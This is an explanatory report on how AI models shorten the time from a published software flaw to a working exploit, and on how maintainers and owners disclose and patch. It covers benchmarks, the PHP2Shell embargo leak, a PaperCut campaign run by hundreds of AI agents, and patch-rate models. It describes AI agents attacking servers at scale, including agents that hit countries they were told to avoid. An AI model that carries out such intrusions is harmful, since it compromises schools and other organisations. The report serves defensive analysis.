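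Language models have made exploits easier to develop, and published descriptions of flaws help the models a great deal. In 2024 Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 15 known flaws, with up to five attempts at each. It exploited 87% of them with the public description and 7% without it.

Later tests used more flaws or harder ones. *CVE-Bench* (2025) tested AI agents on 40 critical flaws in web applications. In *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025), Saad Ullah and colleagues gave a team of agents the public records of 841 flaws and asked them to rebuild the vulnerable software from those records, then attack it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 100 known flaws in the core of Linux, and the model picked out 40 that looked exploitable.

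| Test | Flaws attempted | Working exploits | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, 2024 | 15 | 87% within five attempts, 40% of single attempts | $8.80 per exploit |
| CVE-Bench, 2025 | 40 | 13% at best | – |
| Ullah and colleagues, 2025 | 841 | 51% | $2.77 per flaw on average |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 40 | More than half | Under $2,000 for each of two examples |

The scores don't form a trend, because the flaws differ widely in difficulty. A mistake in a small web application may need only one well-chosen request, while an exploit for Linux has to get past several protections. The two Linux examples each took the model less than a day, compared with RAND's median of 22 days. Some simple cases go much faster. In August 2025 the researchers Efi Weiss and Nahman Khayet reported that their system could produce an exploit in 10 to 15 minutes for about a dollar. They showed about a dozen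 successes, but these give little indication of how often the system fails.

Even GPT-6 Cyber, one of the newest models, failed just over half of the tasks in OpenAI's test of turning known flaws into exploits. Such failures matter less to an attacker than they would to a defender. At the rates Ullah and colleagues measured, an attacker could try a thousand newly published flaws for less than $3,000 and expect about 500 exploits. A defender who uses all the affected software has to install every fix, or guess which flaws the attacker will manage to exploit.

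Still, the agents in these tests attacked copies of the software set up for testing, and a real server may have a different configuration and extra protections. In December 2025 Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recorded attempts to exploit React2Shell, a serious flaw in popular web software, within hours of its disclosure. But attackers can make attempts before they have a working exploit, and this distinction mattered for PHP in October 2026.

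### When a rumour is enough

Attackers may not have to wait for the patched version to be released. Anil Madhavapeddy is a computer scientist at Cambridge who helps maintain the compiler for OCaml, a programming language. In a post that the programmer Willison (2026) discussed on 28 August, Madhavapeddy wrote that his website began receiving probes about ten minutes after maintainers shared a security fix for discussion. The probes were looking for the same kind of mistake that the fix corrected. Maintainers usually discuss a fix for several days and aim to publish the new version within about two weeks.

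The timing may have been a coincidence. Automated scanners constantly test websites for common mistakes, and Madhavapeddy couldn't see who had sent the probes or why. The other half of the finding is stronger. Madhavapeddy knew only roughly what the flaw was about, but AI agents set to look for it found a way to exploit it well before the public patch was available. This is one expert's experience, without a count of failures, but it fits the other evidence. The ten cheap models that Simecek and colleagues tested found many known flaws once pointed to the right files, and a rumour can narrow a search in much the same way. If it narrows the search from a thousand files to ten, an attacker can search those ten a hundred times as thoroughly for the same money.

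That makes embargoes less reliable. These are the periods in which the few people who know about a flaw keep it secret while they prepare a fix. Keeping the details secret used to be enough, but now somebody may reveal the flaw by mentioning that one part of a program has a serious problem, or by posting an unexplained change to the code.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 people know about a flaw and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing it on any given day. The chance of a leak is about 3% in a week and 26% in 60 days. If a vague hint is as useful as the full details, people will reveal the flaw more often. If each person's daily chance rises to 1 in 1,000, the chance of a leak is about 30% in a week and 95% in 60 days. This example leaves out the chance that somebody else finds the flaw independently. Even so, shortening an embargo, or telling fewer people, probably matters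 more now than it did.

Madhavapeddy thinks current open-source embargo practice can't survive exploits this fast, and Willison agrees that projects need new procedures. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes the main proposal as faster patching and releases. A reader commenting on Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) adds two more of Madhavapeddy's suggestions: developing fixes in private, and having the companies that carry web traffic block attacks until owners have patched. Developing fixes in private would have prevented the ten-minute problem, but it also excludes volunteers who might notice a mistake in the fix.

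### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs on the server behind a web page. About 70% of websites whose server language is known use it, including those built with WordPress. In October 2026 its maintainers fixed two flaws, nicknamed *PHP2Shell*, that could let a stranger take over a server without a password. The flaws affected every version from 5.4 onwards.

In 2024 the security company Quarkslab spent two months auditing PHP for Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency. The budget covered only the most critical parts, according to The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025). Follow-up work found early signs of the problem behind one of the flaws, but a safe fix was hard to design because it could break existing programs and extensions. OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) reports that the PHP Foundation, which pays some of the maintainers,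 blames both a lack of resources and weaknesses in its decision-making. According to Ferreira's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026), a small team of maintainers had known about the bug for two years.

In August 2026, researchers from the security companies Calif and Wiz found the two flaws while working with Patch the Planet, OpenAI's programme for open-source projects. Riley (2026), in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*, reports that the audit used an AI model to show that an attacker could exploit the flaws in practice. For the older problem, AI mainly helped to show how dangerous it was. The project scheduled the patches for 21 October, seven to twelve weeks after the discovery.

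The table lists the events in order. Most of it comes from Poireault's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (2026), and the entry for the first attempt on a smaller network of decoys comes from OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026).

| Date and time (GMT) | Event |
|---|---|
| August | Researchers find the flaws with help from AI |
| 17 October | Somebody tries to exploit them on one of Amazon's decoy servers |
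| 20 October | A pseudonymous user of the forum Hacker News leaks some details |
| 20 October, 21:57 | OffSeq's decoys record their first attempt |
| 21 October, 02:00 to 08:00 | Amazon's decoys record more attempts, probably by several attackers |
| 21 October, about 14:00 | The project releases patches for versions 8.2 to 8.5 |
| 21 October, within two hours of the release | Cloudflare counts hundreds of thousands of attempts, and later millions |

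The patches came out on the planned day and at about the planned time, though many news reports called this an emergency release. The leak deprived defenders of the last day of secrecy, but it also warned them. French public bodies, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and the University of Vienna took websites offline until they could install the patches.

Amazon's threat-intelligence team traced the attempt on 17 October to a commercial service that hides its users' locations, and concluded that a real attacker was probably behind it. The team doesn't know how the attacker learned of the flaws. Somebody may have broken the embargo, or another AI-assisted search may have found the same flaws, as often happens. Amazon also doesn't know whether this attempt, or those on the morning of 21 October, would have worked on a real server.

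In the first few days after the release, there were many attempts but no confirmed victims. Wordfence, a firewall for WordPress, had blocked 74,000 attempts and probes by 22 October, and its maker saw no confirmed break-in on the more than 5 million sites it protects. Dozens of experts told Greig (*Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, 2026) that no attempt had succeeded by 23 October. The security company Sophos had reported a successful attack but then withdrew the report.

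The number of attempts is a poor guide to the danger, because one attacker can send the same request to millions of machines. OffSeq's decoys received attempts from only nine internet addresses in 48 hours, and one of those made 269 requests. Decoys this simple can't be broken into, so they record what attackers try but not whether it works.

In late October, SC Media UK reported in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* that some attackers had now succeeded. On 28 October, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China had attacked targets in four countries. They had compromised 24 firewalls and got into a network with ties to the US government. But nobody had reported mass exploitation like that of WannaCry.

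### What limited the damage

Fast patching can't explain why the first two days were quiet. On 22 October the internet-scanning company Censys counted more than 41 million exposed PHP services on affected versions and about 1 million on a fixed version. Some of the 41 million may have been safe, since Linux distributors sometimes add a fix without changing the version number, but most were probably unpatched.

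The better explanation is that the exploits were bad. Spencer McIntyre of VulnCheck told Greig that many were "garbage and nonfunctional" and that the public ones worked only in laboratory conditions or on unusually configured servers. Operating systems routinely shuffle where a program keeps things in memory, which makes exploits for this kind of flaw unreliable, and most attackers had no way around this. McIntyre's team found one within two days of the release, but said that the work was far from trivial and that it knew of no other public or commercial exploit that could get around the shuffling.

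This is also useful evidence about AI. Attackers with AI tools had the patch, the leaked details and an enormous number of targets, yet the exploits they published in the first two days mostly didn't work, a worse result than one would expect from the benchmarks. However, a capable attacker has good reason to keep a working exploit private, so the public exploits show only the weaker part of what attackers had. Marcus Hutchins, who triggered WannaCry's kill switch in 2017, told Greig that memory shuffling mainly hinders mass attacks and does little to stop a careful attack on one target. The break-ins that Corvin describes fit that view.

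Warnings and filters helped too, though it is hard to tell how much. Some owners had taken their sites offline before the patches came out, and companies such as Cloudflare could block many of the attempts they recognised.

The latest post-mortem, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026), appeared on 3 December and asks whether the response was an overreaction. The small amount of known damage can't settle that, because on 20 October no owner could know that the exploits would be so poor, and VulnCheck's success shows that a much worse attack was technically possible. A university that closes its website for a day loses little compared with the damage an intruder could do, but closing an online shop or a hospital's appointment system does much more harm.

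It is still unknown who made the first attempt, how many intruders have stayed hidden and how many old servers will ever be safe. Hutchins also warned that somebody had built a scanner that recognises vulnerable systems remotely, so attackers may have lists of targets ready for a better exploit. The fix also had gaps. On 23 November, Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that another flaw let attackers achieve the same result, and owners who had hurried to patch in October had to patch again.

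### Choosing what to publish, and when

Maintainers have to decide how long to keep a flaw secret, and how much to tell people when the patch comes out.

PHP's maintainers chose a fairly long embargo because they needed time to find a fix that wouldn't break other people's software and to prepare it for four versions of PHP. An embargo also lets Linux suppliers and hosting companies prepare their own updates, so that owners can install them on the day the flaw becomes public. In this case, nobody is known to have attacked for at least the first six weeks. But staff at any of those companies might accidentally reveal details, and the embargo protects nobody if an attacker has already found the flaw.

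The opposite choice is to release each fix as soon as it is ready. This suits a company that runs a website on its own servers, because it can publish and install the fix in one step. It is riskier for software that other people have to install. A hurried fix is more likely to be incomplete, and one released on a Friday evening may give attackers a weekend before many owners see it. The curl project compromises by handling minor flaws in public and keeping only serious ones under embargo. But this depends on the maintainers judging severity correctly, and attackers can sometimes combine several minor flaws into a serious attack.

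Some maintainers fix a flaw without mentioning security, hoping attackers won't notice one important change among hundreds of routine ones. That was reasonable when a person had to read them all, but an AI model can check every change to a popular project each day and pick out those that look like security fixes. Meanwhile, people who run the software see no reason to install the update quickly, so silence now hides the flaw from defenders better than from attackers. It may still delay attackers by a few days if the change is subtle.

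Bundling fixes into occasional releases lets owners plan ahead, test the fixes together and restart their machines once. Microsoft has published most of its patches on the second Tuesday of each month since 2003. PHP also bundles fixes, on a smaller scale. *PHP 30 July 2026 security releases* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists fixes to the parts of PHP that handle images, databases and archives, all of which came out in four versions on the same day. But finished fixes have to wait for the next release. If engineers finish them evenly through the month, the average wait for a monthly release is about two weeks, during which somebody else may find the flaw. A bundled release also gives attackers several flaws to study at once, and they can begin with the easiest.

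A more attractive idea is to install the fix automatically before publishing the details. WordPress did this in 2017. It released a patch for a serious flaw on 26 January, let automatic updates install it on millions of sites, and described the flaw on 1 February. Its developers knew of no attacks before the description came out. Afterwards, attackers defaced more than a million pages on sites that hadn't updated. Google also restricts access to details of Chrome security bugs until most users have the fix.

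This approach protects people who accept automatic updates but exposes those who don't. It also depends on attackers not learning much from the update itself, which they receive at the same time as everyone else. Keeping quiet for a week was a reasonable risk in 2017, but it is much riskier when an AI model can study the changed code within minutes. WordPress would probably have to get the patch onto most sites within hours to be as safe today.

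Brumley and colleagues suggested a way around this in 2008. A company could send every machine an encrypted patch in advance, then publish the key that unlocks it. Because the key is so small, it would reach the machines far faster than a patch would, and they could all install the patch at nearly the same moment. This would work best for browsers and operating systems, whose makers control the update service. It wouldn't help machines that are switched off, and a faulty patch would cause problems everywhere at once. It would also be hard to do for PHP, which has no updater of its own and which owners get from many different suppliers.

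A short embargo followed by rapid automatic installation looks best for serious flaws in software with a good update service. Most open-source projects have no such service, but they can shorten their embargoes, keep the fix private until the day of release, and have every supplier's version ready at the same time. PHP's maintainers seem to have done most of this, but other people still had to update tens of millions of machines.

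### Fixes that miss the release

A project can also publish a fix but leave it out of the version people use. Developers usually make changes in a project's *main branch*, the copy of the code that will become the next version. Users run a released version, which may be months or years old. To protect them, a maintainer has to copy the fix into each released version the project still supports (*backporting*) and then publish an update.

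In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), Nisimi, of Orca Security, describes finding many well-known projects whose maintainers had fixed serious flaws in the main branch but not in the latest release. The maintainers usually knew that they were fixing a security flaw. The public record of the change often even included the number of the security notice, which made the gap easy to find.

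This is about the worst possible order of events, because attackers can read the fix while the owners have nothing to install. Nobody intends it, but only the maintainers know which old versions they still support, so they do most backporting by hand, and a small team busy with new features can easily forget. Some projects have a label for changes that need backporting but never use it, and others have automated backporting that doesn't work properly.

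Nisimi runs an automated search for these gaps and says it has found thousands. That count calls for caution because Nisimi is a researcher at a company that sells security products, and the maintainers haven't confirmed it. Some of the fixes may be for code that isn't in the released version. But anyone can easily check whether a particular project has such a gap, which is why the gaps are dangerous. Bressers points out that this kind of search used to be very hard and has become very easy.

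The online-shop software Magento may be an example. Its owner, Adobe, published a security bulletin in October 2025. Five months later, in March 2026, the security company Sansec described how attackers could use flaws covered by that bulletin to take over some shops, and Akamai warned in *Magento PolyShell* that every production version was affected and that many shops remained at risk while Adobe worked on the problem.

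Missing backports should be among the easier problems to solve with AI. Each night, a model could compare a project's main branch with every supported version and draft the missing fixes, which the maintainers would then have to check and release. Attackers are looking at the same public code, so if a project doesn't run this comparison, they may run it to find versions that are still vulnerable.

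In other cases maintainers deliberately leave old versions unpatched because they can't support every version forever. PHP's official patches in October covered only version 8.2 and later. The project advised users of 8.1 or earlier to move to a newer version, which can mean rewriting parts of a website. OffSeq lists adapted fixes for versions 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, but only as source code, and the owner of a neglected website is unlikely to look for them.

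## Installing the fix on every machine

Installing a patch usually takes longer than writing it. The credit-rating agency Moody's found that the median time to patch a known exploited flaw is 87 days, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*. Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, puts the average *time to exploit* at minus 7 days. Time to exploit runs from a flaw's disclosure or patch to its first known use in an attack, and it is negative if the attack came first. The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that defenders are three months too late.

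### A time to exploit below zero

Mandiant's average time to exploit fell from 63 days for 2018 and 2019 to 44 days for 2020 and early 2021, and then to 32 days for 2021 and 2022, according to Duo. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* reported an average of 5 days for 2023. The average was minus 1 day in 2024. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026), who runs Mandiant's consulting business, estimates minus 7 days for 2025.

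The average can fall below zero only because zero-days count as negative numbers. Suppose attackers start using seven flaws 25 days before the patch and three others 35 days after it. The average is (7 × −25 + 3 × 35) / 10 = −7 days. No owner could have patched the seven in time, but everyone had five weeks to patch the other three. If investigators then learn that attacks on one of the seven began 100 days earlier than they thought, the average drops to −17, although no attacker has become faster.

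The average also leaves out flaws with no known attacks, which are nearly all of them. In the first half of 2026, the number of flaws newly recorded as exploited was 1.4% of the number of flaws published, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

Attackers seem to have become faster at exploiting flaws that already have a patch. When the average time to exploit fell from 44 days to 32, the share of zero-days hardly changed, so a shift in that share can't explain the fall. By 2023 the share had risen from about 62% to 70%, which probably explains some of the drop to 5 days. Of the flaws first exploited after a patch came out in 2023, 12% were exploited within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month, according to CPO Magazine. An owner who patched within a week was in time for most of them.

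AI agents can't have caused most of this decline. The average was already below zero in 2024, and Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. The three flaws Mandiant's investigators saw most often in 2025 were all zero-days in business server software, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

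Other companies get very different results. The table adds figures from the security company Rapid7, from VulnCheck, and from Moody's (as reported in SecureWorld's *Corporate Perimeter Hygiene Lags Behind AI Threats, Report Shows*).

| Measured by | Period | Time to exploit | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | 2025 | Mean of −7 days | Exploited flaws, including zero-days |
| Rapid7 | 2025 | Median of 5 days, mean of 28.5 | Time until CISA listed the flaw as exploited |
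| Moody's | 2025 | Mean of 44 days | Public disclosure to first attack |
| VulnCheck | First half of 2026 | Median of 80 days | Publication of the CVE to first evidence of attack |

More recent figures disagree just as much. Rapid7 found that 71% of vulnerability exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026). In VulnCheck's data for the first half of the year, only 39% of exploited flaws had evidence of attack within a month of publication, even counting those attacked beforehand. VulnCheck includes many old flaws, and 11% of its cases were more than four years old when the first evidence of attack appeared.

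Rapid7's and VulnCheck's median times to attack both fell, VulnCheck's from 120 days in 2025 to 80. But attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication in the first half of 2026, much the same as in earlier periods, and the share attacked on or before publication fell from 29% to 23%. If AI had set off a rush of very early attacks by June, both the count and the share would probably have risen.

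### How long owners take

Moody's figure of 87 days is for flaws with recorded attacks. The median for all other flaws was 107 days, so evidence of real attacks sped up patching by only about three weeks. The data date from February 2026 and cover flaws disclosed in the previous two years. Moody's warns that both timelines may have changed since then.

The American telecoms company Verizon, which publishes a large annual study of data breaches, reported in 2026 that the median time to patch was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* adds that the more than 13,000 organisations in the study had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38%. They had partly fixed another 58% and left 16% untouched, according to Blizine (2026).

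Verizon starts counting when an organisation detects the flaw on its systems, whereas Moody's starts at disclosure, which partly explains why Verizon's figure is 43 days and Moody's is 87. Verizon also counts a flaw as fixed only once the organisation has fixed it everywhere. The security company Qualys, which supplied the underlying records, counts each flaw on each machine separately. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives a median of 9 days on that measure. Verizon's figure is longer because most machines get the patch fairly quickly but the last few take longer.

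Patching got worse in 2025 mainly because there was more to patch. The median organisation had 16 known exploited flaws, up from 11 a year earlier. Qualys's count of such flaws across all the machines it tracks rose from 69 million to 527 million in four years, although some of that growth may come from tracking more machines. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35% of the affected machines were still vulnerable, up from 27% in 2024. Owners were already falling behind before the boom in AI-assisted flaw-finding. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out that the boom came after October 2025, when Verizon's data end.

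### What slow installation costs

A simple model shows how the two clocks interact. Suppose that owners install a patch at a steady rate with a half-life of h days, so that after every h days half of the remaining machines have it. The share still open after t days is 2^(−t/h). If attacks begin on day T and continue indefinitely, the average machine is exposed for

(h / ln 2) × 2^(−T/h) days.

The table uses Moody's median as the half-life for slow owners and two days for fast ones.

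| Half-life of installation | Attacks begin | Machines open on that day | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87 days | Day 4 | 97% | 122 days |
| 87 days | Day 14 | 89% | 112 days |
| 43.5 days | Day 4 | 94% | 59 days |
| 2 days | Day 4 | 25% | 17 hours |
| 2 days | Day 14 | 0.8% | 32 minutes |

The slow owners gain little from a delay in the attack. Keeping a working exploit from attackers for ten more days cuts their exposure from 122 days to 112, while installing twice as fast cuts it to 59. The fast owners gain more from the delay than from faster installation. Ten more days cut their exposure from 17 hours to about half an hour, while installing twice as fast would cut it only to about two hours. So efforts to slow attackers down, such as restricting the strongest AI models, mostly help people who already patch quickly.

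If attackers start exploiting a zero-day a week before the patch comes out, the average exposure is 133 days for a slow owner and 10 for a fast one. For seven of those 10 days, the fast owner has no patch to install.

The model assumes that every unpatched machine has the same chance of getting the patch each day, that the patch works, and that attackers can reach every open machine from the day they have an exploit. It also uses a median across companies as if it applied to individual machines. Many exposed machines are never attacked, so exposure doesn't always lead to a break-in.

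The model treats every exposed day as equally dangerous, which may be its weakest point. If an attacker instead hit every unpatched machine at once on day 4, halving the 87-day half-life would save only 3% of the machines, and the ten-day delay would save 8%. Owners would have to patch within days to avoid such an attack.

Real installation also slows down towards the end. In Qualys's records, about 9% of the affected machines are in a long tail that owners may never fix. Suppose those machines stay open for a year and owners patch the rest with a half-life of 15.5 days, which fits the 35% still open after four weeks. CISA lists only flaws that are already under attack, so exposure starts at once. The 9% then contribute about 33 days to the average exposure, compared with about 20 days from the other 91%.

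*Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports similar evidence from the security company Detectify. At 1,293 firms, between 86% and 97% of the serious flaws still open were at least 90 days old. Such a count always overrepresents old flaws, because quickly fixed ones drop out of it. But if firms installed fixes steadily at Moody's rate and new flaws appeared at a constant rate, only about half of the open flaws would be that old.

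### Four days after the PaperCut patch

PaperCut makes software that schools and offices use to track and charge for printing. On 27 August 2026 it released emergency patches for two flaws that together let an outsider take over a print server. Four days later an attacker, probably Russian-speaking, began using AI to build an exploit from the patches. GreyNoise, a company that runs decoy machines to study attackers, had been watching one of the attacker's addresses since July and reconstructed the sequence of events.

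| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August | PaperCut publishes its security notice |
| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker begins with an empty workspace |
| 31 August, 18:39 | First break-in, at an organisation in Australia |
| 31 August, 21:00 | The attacker has full control of that organisation's network |
| 1 September, 08:30 | AI agents begin the main campaign and enter 11 organisations in 26 seconds |
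| 1 September, 23:12 | The agents have broken into more than 223 servers |
| 2 September, 15:45 | Last recorded break-in |

The campaign reached at least 440 servers belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Education accounted for 204 of the servers, probably because many of PaperCut's customers are schools and universities. The United States had 98 victims and the United Kingdom 59.

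Hundreds of AI agents did the work, using a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They ran in Codex, OpenAI's software for running long tasks with a model, but GreyNoise stresses that the model was not OpenAI's. DeepSeek's main models are open-weight, so vetting by OpenAI or Anthropic could not have stopped this attack. Moody's cites a UK AI Security Institute estimate that open-weight models are now four to seven months behind the best models in hacking ability, down from six to ten.

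The attacker had told the agents to avoid 28 countries, including Russia, China and Brazil, but GreyNoise's list of victims includes 20 servers in eight of those countries. A Cloudflare firewall stopped at least one attack.

The attacker took passwords or similar credentials from 280 of the servers but gained full control of only 12 organisations' networks. GreyNoise says that when it stopped watching, the attacker hadn't yet followed up on many of the break-ins, so the small number doesn't show that most defences held. Where the attacker gained full control, it took between 5 and 144 minutes.

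English schools had only one full working day, Friday 28 August, to read the notice and install the patch. The patch came out on Thursday, and the main campaign began the following Tuesday morning. Of the four days in between, three were a weekend and a public holiday, and most schools in England were still on their summer break.

It isn't clear whether this was the first attack. SC Media describes the flaws as "actively exploited" when it mentions the emergency patches, which could mean that someone else had already used the flaws as zero-days. But the patches were available for all 440 servers in GreyNoise's count before this attack.

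### Why installation is slow

Owners have to know a machine exists before they can patch it. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes companies that install network devices at the edge of their systems and then lose track of them. A large company may also have the same flawed component in dozens of products from different suppliers.

Then somebody has to check that the patch won't break anything, such as an old payroll program that the patch's maker has never seen. Many patches also require a restart. An office can restart a laptop at lunchtime, but a hospital has to wait for an agreed maintenance period to restart its patient records system. Mandiant recommends staggered schedules for network devices, so that a bad patch doesn't disrupt the whole business. Some owners aren't allowed to install a patch until a supplier approves it, as hospitals found with their scanners during WannaCry.

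Caution about updates is reasonable. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, grounding flights and closing shops. CrowdStrike withdrew it within an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand.

The growing number of patches makes installing them harder. If each patch needs a meeting, the queue gets longer. According to Poireault, Microsoft broke its own record for the number of patches in three consecutive monthly releases in 2026.

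AI can shorten much of this work. A model can compare a new security notice with a company's records and list the machines that probably need the patch. It can read the notes that come with the patch, run the company's usual tasks on a test copy, investigate any failures and prepare a way to undo the change. It helps much less with waiting. As an invented example, suppose a company takes 43 days to fix a flaw everywhere: 5 to find the machines, 10 to test the patch, 18 to wait for maintenance periods and 10 to chase the last few owners. If AI did the first two jobs instantly, the company would still need 28 days.

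Verizon's researchers suspect that organisations are close to the limit of how fast they can patch. In a passage quoted by runZero, they write that even at their best, organisations fix only 30% to 40% of known exploited flaws in the first week after detection, and they compare this limit to the speed of light. The report's lead author, Alex Pinto, went further in a presentation covered by IT Brew's *By the numbers* and called patching faster "impossible" at current volumes.

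The comparison with physics is too strong, because the limit comes from how companies organise the work. Abbasi says it applies to any process that depends on people to rank flaws, approve changes and wait for maintenance periods, and proposes automating the whole process with software. Qualys sells such software, but the argument doesn't depend on that, because hundreds of millions of people already use devices that patch themselves.

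### Machines that patch themselves

Each copy of a browser such as Chrome checks for updates, downloads them and installs them the next time the user restarts it, which takes seconds. Nobody has to list the machines that need the update. The maker has also tested the update on a product it knows well, whereas an office's mixture of old programs is unique to that office.

Phones work in much the same way, though many Android owners must wait for the manufacturer to adapt the update, and old phones eventually stop receiving any. Cloud services can be faster still, because the supplier runs the software and can install one fix for all its customers without any of them having to read the notice. PaperCut, for example, sells a cloud version as well as the two versions that GreyNoise saw under attack, which customers run on their own servers.

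This seems to affect which targets attackers choose. According to SecurityBrief Asia, Google reports that browsers and phones are becoming harder to exploit and that attackers are moving to other targets. Google makes Chrome and Android, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion fits Mandiant's evidence that attackers now concentrate on business servers and network devices.

Makers reduce the risk of a faulty update by sending it to a small share of users first and waiting for complaints. But if attackers can study the update on the first day and a maker takes a week to reach everyone, the last users are exposed for that week. A maker could release the most urgent fixes within a day and the rest more slowly, and AI could help by spotting signs of trouble in the first few thousand installations.

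Offices and schools could let more of their machines update themselves. This is probably the better choice for almost everything at a school with one part-time technician, even if an update occasionally breaks the printers. A company that runs a chemical plant or a payment system has better reasons to test updates first.

### Slow owners can lose while fast ones win

Even if AI helps the best defenders more than it helps attackers, it may leave everyone else worse off. A bank with automatic patching may cut the time it is exposed to a flaw to hours. A school that still patches every few months gains almost nothing, while the attacks it faces have become faster and cheaper to carry out.

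The main reason to worry is that AI could make attacks cheaper. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a criminal needs $5,000 worth of skilled work to attack a school and expects to make $2,000 from it. The attack would lose money, so the school is safe despite its old software. If AI agents cut the cost to $50, the same school becomes worth attacking. Moody's analysts expect something like this, and warn that small and medium-sized companies could become more profitable targets. The PaperCut attacker's agents entered 78 organisations in their first hour, which no criminal would have tried by hand.

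SecureWorld's *The Vulnerability Velocity* reports another finding from Moody's, that companies with more than 10,000 employees have far more unpatched exploited flaws than smaller ones because they have more systems. This is a count rather than a rate, so it doesn't show that large companies patch more slowly. But an attacker needs only one way in, and more unpatched flaws provide more of them. Large companies can at least pay people to watch for intruders and clean up after an attack, which few schools can afford.

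Attackers' limited time also reduces the harm. GreyNoise couldn't tell whether the PaperCut attacker planned to steal data, demand ransoms or sell the access to others. Someone still has to decide what to do with the 395 victims, and the attacker may do nothing more to many of them. This protection is weak, though, because AI agents can also do the follow-up work.

Organisations that patch quickly are still exposed to slower ones, because they buy services from them and share data with them. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 48% of breaches now involve a third party such as a supplier. A bank that patches everything within a day may still have its customers' records stolen from an accountant who patches more slowly.

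In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (April 2026), Google's Francis deSouza predicts that AI will eventually make code harder to exploit than ever, after a dangerous transition. His prediction is about the software that companies produce. For an owner of machines that run this software, the transition ends only when every machine is running the better version.

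### Three days for US agencies

Governments can force some owners to hurry. On 10 June 2026 CISA issued CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding order to US federal civilian agencies that replaced two older sets of patching rules. Paubox lists the four things that now decide how urgent a flaw is:

- whether the affected machine is reachable from the internet;
- whether the flaw is on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities;
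- whether an attacker can automate the whole attack;
- whether the attack gives full or only partial control.

If a flaw falls in the worst category on all four, the agency has three days to fix it and must also check whether anybody has already broken in. Less urgent flaws have deadlines of two weeks or two months, and the least urgent can wait for the next upgrade. According to CyberScoop, agencies were given 180 days to start meeting these deadlines, so they have until 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, set the same date for its matching rules.

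The three-day deadline is much shorter than the median of 43 or 87 days, but it applies to few flaws. Paubox reports that at one large agency CISA studied, only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group, and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Letting agencies postpone most of their patching may be the most useful part of the order, since it frees people to fix the few flaws attackers are using.

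The three-day deadline applies only after CISA has listed the flaw, and by then somebody has usually been attacked. ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Exploitation of PaperCut Vulnerabilities Compromises 440 Servers Globally* says that CISA added the PaperCut flaws on 31 August. An agency that used all three days would have finished patching on 3 September, a day after the last break-in that GreyNoise recorded. CISA's list is also incomplete. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against its decoy machines in the first half of 2026, and CISA had listed only 12 of them.

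According to Abbasi, the best organisations look for flaws that attackers are likely to want and patch those first, rather than waiting for CISA to list them. In 2025 the organisations in Qualys's records fixed 64 million cases before CISA listed the flaw, 30% more than the year before. But the total number of cases grew faster, so the share fixed before listing fell from 17% to 12%. AI might help a great deal in predicting which flaws attackers will use, because on the day a flaw becomes public, a model can estimate how hard it is to exploit.

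The order doesn't bind companies, schools or hospitals. Inside Privacy reports that CISA "strongly encourages" them to adopt similar rules, but a school that couldn't patch a print server in four days needs a technician or automatic updates more than a deadline.

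## Protecting systems that have no fix installed

The PaperCut attacker entered 440 servers but gained full control of only 12 organisations' networks. An exploit normally gives an intruder one machine, often one of little value to them. Someone who takes over a school's print server, for example, can read what the teachers print. To reach pupils' records or lock every computer in the school, the intruder has to find other systems on the network, reach them, and obtain the rights of someone who can open or change them.

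The school can block or notice each of these steps even if it never patches the print server. It can put the printers on a part of the network that has no access to the records (*network separation*) and limit the print server's account to printing (*restricted rights*). It can set a firewall to refuse requests that look like the known attack (a *temporary blocking rule*). It can also watch for things print servers don't normally do, such as logging in to other computers (*detection*). *Defence in depth* means using several such layers, so that an intruder who gets past one still has to get past the others.

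Blocking rules are the closest substitute for a patch. A company that filters web traffic can write one within hours and apply it for all its customers without restarting any machines. Firewalls stopped at least one of the PaperCut attacks and many of the attempts on PHP. But a rule blocks only requests that match its description of the attack, and the flaw remains. An attacker who phrases the request differently may get past, and AI models can keep producing variations. A rule is a good way to gain a week for testing a patch, but it is much less reliable on a machine that will never get one.

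### How many layers a million attacks need

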